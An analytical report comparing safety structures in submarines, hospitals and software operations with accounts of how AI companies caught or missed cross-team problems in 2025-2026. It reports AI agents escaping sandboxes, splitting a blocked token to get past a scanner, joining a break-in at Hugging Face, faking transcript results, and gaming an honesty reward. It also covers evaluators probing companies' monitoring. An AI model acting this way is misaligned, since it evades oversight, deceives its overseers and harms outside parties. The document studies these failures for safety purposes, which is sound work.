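The US Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, after the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The program covers only the systems that keep the sea out and help a submarine recover from flooding. For those systems and any later repairs to them, the Navy requires evidence that someone else can verify, such as a measurement, a test result or an inspection record.

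NASA's case for flying after the October 2002 foam strike would have been weak under this rule. The agency noted in its slides that experienced workers had applied the foam and that no earlier foam loss had seriously damaged a shuttle. Neither point is a test of what a large piece of foam could do to a wing.

SUBSAFE divides authority among a program manager, who controls the budget and schedule; a technical authority, who sets the requirements; and a separate safety and quality group, which checks that the work meets them. The manager can choose among technically acceptable options but can't decide which options are acceptable. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, the head of ship design at the Naval Sea Systems Command, told Congress that his position carried the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). All three parties have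 to agree before the Navy certifies a submarine.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The drop is weaker evidence for the program than it looks, because many of the earlier losses involved much more primitive submarines. Only three happened between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE. One followed a battery explosion and another followed a collision, so the Thresher was the only one that SUBSAFE's rules on flooding were clearly meant to prevent.

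On that narrower count, the Navy lost one submarine in the 18 years before SUBSAFE and no certified submarines in the 63 years since. If the risk had never changed, a single loss would still have had a 22% chance of falling in the first 18 of those 81 years. And because the Navy started the program after it lost Thresher, the earlier period was bound to include a loss. The record is consistent with SUBSAFE working very well, but such losses were too rare to prove it.

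### Hospital handovers

Hospital errors are common enough to count. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied what happened when nine children's hospital training programs in the US and Canada standardized how junior doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift. The method is called I-PASS, after the five things that each handover covers:

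- illness severity,
- a patient summary,
- an action list,
- situation awareness, including plans for what might go wrong, and
- synthesis, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points back.

The researchers collected data at each hospital for six months, spent the next six months training staff and introducing the method, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The hospitals started in three staggered groups. Nurses looked for possible errors in the records of 10,740 admissions, and two doctors classified each possible error without knowing which period it came from.

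| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while the small change in unpreventable harm could easily have been due to chance. One would expect this pattern if better handovers caused the improvement, since they can't prevent harm that doesn't come from a mistake. The time spent on spoken handovers rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient.

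However, the study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old handovers, and the nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. Handovers improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six. Weighted by admissions, about two-thirds of the overall fall came from two hospitals that began with by far the highest error rates. Part of that fall may be due to chance, since a bad period tends to be followed by a better one.

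I-PASS combines what two doctors know, and its last step requires the receiving doctor to show that they have taken in the information. It doesn't give anyone new power to stop treatment. OpenAI's on-call staff could have used something similar in June 2026 to tell their leaders about the agents' message board. The hospital handovers were easier in one respect, because both doctors had the same training and were responsible for the same patient. At an AI company, a reliability engineer may not know which details a safety researcher needs.

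### Surgical checklists

Surgeons, anesthetists and nurses use a surgical checklist to confirm important points together before, during and after an operation. The person running the list, often a nurse, is supposed to hold up the next stage until the team has dealt with every item, but a nurse may not do this when the surgeon is impatient.

In 2009, Haynes and colleagues published an international study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after hospitals introduced it, and deaths in the hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

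Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the hospitals adopted checklists. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither difference was statistically significant. Complications in children's surgery in Ontario didn't improve either.

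The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a reduction in deaths close to the near-halving reported in 2009, but not a smaller benefit. Its results are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. A 20% reduction would mean about 150 fewer deaths among the 106,370 procedures in the later period.

One possible reason for the difference is that Ontario's staff completed the form without really using it. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of Harvard questioned those figures in an editorial, as reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths fell only among patients with completed lists, but Urbach and colleagues caution that those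 patients probably differed from the rest in other ways.

Ontario also required checklists without requiring formal team training. "If it is mandated, it may not achieve the same result," Urbach said, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using an education program or other special measure to introduce the checklist. Other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive training or a much broader safety system, so the checklist itself may have contributed only part of the improvement.

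The early results may also have overstated the benefit. The 2009 study had no randomized comparison group, and people may take more care when they know researchers are watching. Hospitals whose results improve are also more likely to publish them. But Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which can miss complications, though they are much more reliable for deaths.

A release checklist at an AI company could leave the same uncertainty. If each team ticks a box saying it has considered the others' changes, a 100% completion rate won't show whether anyone discussed them.

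### Error budgets in software operations

Google's engineers popularized a rule that connects reliability directly to the release of new features. The company sets a reliability target and treats the failures that the target allows as a budget:

error budget = (1 − target) × period.

A 99.9% availability target leaves a budget of about 43 minutes of downtime over 30 days (0.001 × 43,200 minutes). The product team can release new features while some of the budget remains. Once failures have used it up, the team must work on reliability instead until the service is back within its target, though it can still release urgent repairs and security fixes.

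Suppose a new feature takes a chatbot offline for 30 minutes on the 3rd of the month, leaving 13 minutes in its downtime budget. On the 12th, another release causes a 20-minute outage, putting the service about seven minutes over budget. If the budget covers a rolling 30 days, feature releases stop for three weeks, until the first outage no longer counts.

The rule gives the product team a reason to care about outages, because outages can now block its releases. The two teams agree on the limit in advance, so they don't have to argue over each launch. The reliability team also has less reason to object to a risky release when most of the budget remains. An executive may still be able to override the freeze, so the rule works only if overrides are uncommon.

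Most evidence for error budgets comes from companies describing their own practice, without a comparison group. A budget also covers only the failures the company counts. In the pharmacy example, each error message would have used some of the budget, while a wrong dose delivered promptly would have used none, so the rule would have rewarded the switch to saved copies.

### Why severe harms are hard to budget for

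To build a safety version, a company would need a definition of harm that its teams couldn't easily reinterpret, a limit agreed in advance, and a way to detect most violations within days. This could work for fairly common and reversible problems. For example, the pharmacy could compare its database logs with prescription changes every day and freeze changes to the chatbot after the second wrong dose in a month.

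Rare harms provide too little data to run such a rule. If a company checks n conversations and finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million conversations therefore requires properly checking about three million conversations and finding no harm. If society would tolerate a disaster at most once a century, showing that the rate is that low would take about 300 years without one.

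For a severe enough harm, the first event also uses up the whole budget, and a freeze afterward can't undo it. The company would have to count early warnings, such as an agent reaching a network it was supposed to avoid. But if every reported warning stops the reporting team's releases, that team has a reason to hide warnings or classify them as something else. A separate team should probably do the counting, using logs that the product team doesn't control.

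In effect, NASA's limit for dangerous debris on shuttle flights was zero. The first flight exceeded that limit, and NASA kept flying for more than 20 years.

### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below considers how strong the evidence is that each structure reduces harm, not how useful it would be at an AI company.

| Structure | What it joins | Who can stop work | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
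| 1. Handover protocol | What the outgoing and incoming staff know | Nobody gains this power | Moderate, with less measured harm across nine sites but no comparison group |
| 2. Surgical checklist | What the operating team knows | The person running the list, at least on paper | Mixed, with large early benefits that Ontario didn't reproduce |
| 3. SUBSAFE | Design requirements, inspection and program management | Any of three separate authorities | Suggestive, with a very good record but few relevant losses to compare |
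| 4. NASA's technical authority | Engineering and hazard evidence from the whole program | The authority, by refusing a waiver or a launch | Weak, since its independence slipped and its effect on accidents is unknown |
| 5. Error budget | Reliability results and feature releases | A rule agreed in advance, unless an executive overrides it | Weak, mostly companies' own accounts of ordinary outages |

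Checklists rank above SUBSAFE because researchers have tested them on far more cases, though with conflicting results. SUBSAFE could easily be more effective than checklists.

Hospital handovers are the best-supported of these structures, though they give nobody the power to stop anything. Their evidence is stronger partly because researchers can count hospital errors in months but may wait decades for a submarine to sink. A company worried about rare disasters therefore has to consider where its warnings get lost as well as how strong the evidence is. A better handover might have helped OpenAI's incident leaders, but it would have done little for Columbia, because NASA's managers had known about the foam for two decades and needed someone else to decide whether it was dangerous.

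## What has caught problems that cross teams inside AI companies

Hospitals can compare error rates before and after they change how doctors hand over patients, but AI companies have published only scattered accounts of caught problems. A company can also claim that almost any safety measure prevented something. A stricter rule is to count a success only when an identifiable group found or stopped a problem that individual teams had missed, and few cases clearly meet it. The rule also requires noting whether the group acted before or after any harm.

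### Stopping work across a company

In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, which were growing in number faster than it could vet them. It had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. When staff traced the error, they found several misconfigurations and other problems in code that had become messy over time.

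The freeze lasted about a month. The monitoring and environment quality teams rebuilt the shared software, while the owners of individual environments tested and repaired their own. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and these needed repairs and a new certification before they could go back into training.

This is probably the clearest case of a company-wide freeze finding faults that ordinary reviews had missed. The freeze kept the flagged environments out of later training runs, but earlier models may already have learned from them. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, which is plausible, but no comparison supports it. The company also doesn't say how many owners already knew their environments were faulty. If many did, the freeze mainly gave them time to make repairs they had been putting off.

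In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before it learned these habits and changed the training environments, which stopped the problem during training. Anthropic doesn't name the team that noticed the problem, so it's unclear whether catching it took more than one team.

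Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring. Its security team led the effort, which took priority over other work, including research. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer. The engineers temporarily had no competing feature work, an arrangement that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports. But Anthropic doesn't list any problems the engineers found, only the protections they built, so the transfer doesn't count as an example of catching a problem that crossed teams.

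Neither effort dealt properly with evaluations. A company-wide stop covers only the activities that someone thinks to include, and one of Claude's break-ins during outside hacking tests happened in the same month as the freeze. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-in until July.

### A lesson that didn't reach the hacking tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted them on the public coding site GitHub, following the benchmark's instructions. In another, a scanner blocked an access token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined it later.

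OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and added a monitor that examines a whole session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. It then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior and missed only low-severity actions. OpenAI therefore caught the problem during the monitored trial, before wider use but after at least one unauthorized public post.

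The lesson doesn't seem to have reached the people running OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI published its account on July 20, the day its responders linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and said it had restored access several weeks earlier. So when it restarted the tests on July 7, some staff had probably already learned that a persistent model would look for holes in its sandbox and built a monitor to watch for it. OpenAI doesn't say whether those staff told the people running the tests.

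After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. The most serious alerts now page the safety, security and research teams together. Nobody has to decide first whose problem it is, which should make a warning harder to misclassify. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI announced the arrangement in August but didn't describe any alert that the three teams had handled together.

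### Reviews by other teams and organizations

In 2025, Anthropic asked its own stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to check its assessment of whether its models might sabotage people's work or oversight. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both groups saw unpublished evidence and agreed the risk was very low, but doubted some of the reasoning. The process led Anthropic to revise its list of ways a model could cause serious harm, and supported training changes meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. Anthropic made these changes before any known sabotage, although the models were already in use.

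METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected the public version to change to match the second. METR's evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another Anthropic report, included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can compare what one team wrote with what another team doubted. It's harder to tell whether a better report changed any decision about a model.

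A report can also leave out an important risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the August 2026 edition excluded cyber risks from its core threats. Hacking tests had produced that summer's most serious incidents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the edition disclosed that a classifier, an automated filter, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. It's unclear whether preparing the report helped uncover the gap.

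Outsiders who tried to defeat the companies' monitoring got more concrete results. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises. In one, published in March 2026, a METR employee found several new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents. In the other, published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found a number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. These findings fit the strict rule fairly well, since named outsiders found the weaknesses by looking for them, not because of an attack. But the March exercise didn't prevent the break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July, which happened in tests that Anthropic monitored much less closely.

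Tests of finished models were even less likely to reveal what was happening at OpenAI. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package server. METR had access to the model and to OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. A research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release carried out most of the break-in, so a pre-release test would never have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

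### Other companies and governments

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic believes no single research team can think of every useful test, according to VentureBeat. Models that reason before answering generally did well. The companies tested models that were already public, so they could only catch weaknesses after release. It's unclear whether either company changed a model as a result.

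OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in had a clearer effect, since it prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. An earlier, more general warning had less effect. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies had acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from sandboxes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An OpenAI team first saw an agent using the internet without permission that same month, but METR couldn't make OpenAI act on the report.

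Government testers have found serious problems too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and add malicious code to an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute detected behavior that the companies' own tests hadn't prevented, but the behavior occurred on the live internet.

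An earlier discovery by US government testers is a better example of combining expertise. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers initially thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. The testers then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Specialists in only ordinary software security or only AI behavior might have missed it. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

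### Six days of outside investigation at OpenAI

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 studying the Hugging Face break-in. They arrived more than two weeks after it ended, so they could only explain the harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

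The investigators also revised the explanation for the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had worked out within about four hours how to produce the secret codes that counted as correct answers. But they believed the scoring system would also check whether they had obtained the codes in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal solutions. OpenAI hadn't switched on the check they were trying to fool. Anyone trying to understand the agents' behavior would have needed that detail from the people who set up the test.

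The investigators also found that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had faked. In these, the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes they saw were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Safety staff depend on transcripts to judge how a model behaves, but protecting those transcripts from tampering is a job for security staff. METR has since argued that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as critical to security.

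OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents, covering June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded

- how the behavior arose in training,
- whether it was part of a wider pattern,
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and
- how OpenAI conducted its own investigation.

The investigators therefore couldn't establish which OpenAI teams knew about the warnings or why the company restarted the tests on July 7. Those two gaps matter most for understanding divided responsibility.

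They also couldn't run the research model responsible for about 95% of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model responsible for the other 5%. Its reviews often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

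Critics objected to calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI defined its scope, could redact non-public information and could decide not to invite the same people again. The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from admitting outsiders, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions and said that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they noted in the text.

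OpenAI also deserves credit for inviting them back twice after an initial two-day visit, which made their account more reliable. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received a much more complete set of 1,196 and substantially revised their report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access. METR published its first results on November 5. According to AP (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

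METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a best estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

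This is the best-documented result so far from an evaluator with such deep access. Anthropic's staff had already written down their uncertainty, so it isn't quite an example of finding a risk that separate teams had missed. METR told the public about that uncertainty, which makes it harder for a company to accept a risk privately while sounding more confident in public. The review came out 83 days after Anthropic's report, a long time for an early warning if development is moving twice as fast.

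Readers also have to take much of this on trust. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations in November.

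| Organization | What it will study | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Two planned assessments |
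| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

It's too early to judge the program by its results, because Transluce wouldn't finish its pilot until late December even if it started as soon as it announced it. The program's terms have already drawn criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. None of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

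The Slack restriction could matter a great deal for risks that cross teams. In the GPT-4o case, employees said the most specific warning about flattery was in a Slack channel. The on-call staff who investigated the agents' scanning in June 2026 knew things their own leaders didn't. An evaluator who sees only model tests and approved documents could miss both the warning and what the on-call staff knew.

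OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the program falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also quotes Apollo's publication rules, which bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which gives readers some protection against being misled by Apollo's silence.

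GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least once a quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern. Escalation would probably help most with the failures at OpenAI, where staff noticed warnings weeks before the harm. An evaluator who can only publish a report months later has no authority to make the company act on a warning.

### A joint approval that failed at Meta

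In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A company spokesperson said such conversations should never have been allowed.

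The departments had all approved the document that contained the rules, so the problem wasn't that each held a different fact. Perhaps each reviewer checked only their own specialty and assumed that someone else had considered the children. If three departments would each spot a bad rule 70% of the time when reading carefully, at least one would catch it 97% of the time. If relying on each other cuts each department's chance to 25%, the chance that at least one catches it falls to 58%, which is worse than the 70% for one careful reader.

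The reviewers may instead have noticed the passages and accepted them. The public reporting doesn't show which happened, and notes of each department's objections would be much better evidence than a list of approvals. Either way, the joint approval failed, and a reporter's questions led to the correction.

### What the review committees have stopped

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the company's closest equivalent to a committee that combines evidence from several teams. Its visible work is mostly deciding which risk category a model belongs in. For o3, which OpenAI describes as its first launch under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the group reviewed the tests for severe dangers and concluded that the model was below the "High" threshold. This shows the group took part in the process, but not that it could have stopped the launch.

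There is no well-documented case of the group blocking a release over its supporters' objections. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of failed safety tests, but that doesn't establish whether the group, an executive or the model's developers made the decision. OpenAI also didn't credit a committee when it explained its August training pause. It isn't clear to outsiders who at Google DeepMind has the power to block a release.

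If a committee never blocks a launch, it may have little power, or teams may fix problems beforehand because they expect it to object. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI published what its committee recommended before each launch and what changed as a result. Anthropic came closer to this when it published its internal team's review alongside its 2025 sabotage assessment.

OpenAI seems to have partly kept its 2025 promise to block launches over a model's behavior. It reported sycophancy results when it released GPT-5 that August, paused the long-running model because of how it behaved, and by September 2026 required its Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use. But the promise also covered cases like GPT-4o, in which testers have a bad feeling about a model whose measurements look good. None of those three actions clearly shows OpenAI stopping a launch for that reason.

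### Who raised the alarm first

Outsiders raised the alarm first in five of seven prominent failures at AI companies. Users complained about the faults on Claude's servers and about the changes to Claude Code. Hugging Face detected the break-in and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warning signs, however. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for its own break-ins, and Reuters prompted Meta to change its rules. The exceptions were GPT-4o's flattery, which worried some testers before the launch, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic itself seems to have discovered after more than two months.

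Five out of seven probably overstates how often companies depend on outsiders, because a company can keep quiet about a problem it fixes early. Suppose a company's staff catch 80 of 100 problems and it publishes 5% of those, while outsiders find the other 20 and all of them become public. Outsiders would account for 20 of the 24 known cases, or 83%, despite finding only 20% of the problems.

Even the successes that became public tend to have been disclosed in connection with a failure. Anthropic published its detailed account of its February rollback, April freeze and staff transfer at the end of August, in a post about how it was responding to the break-ins.
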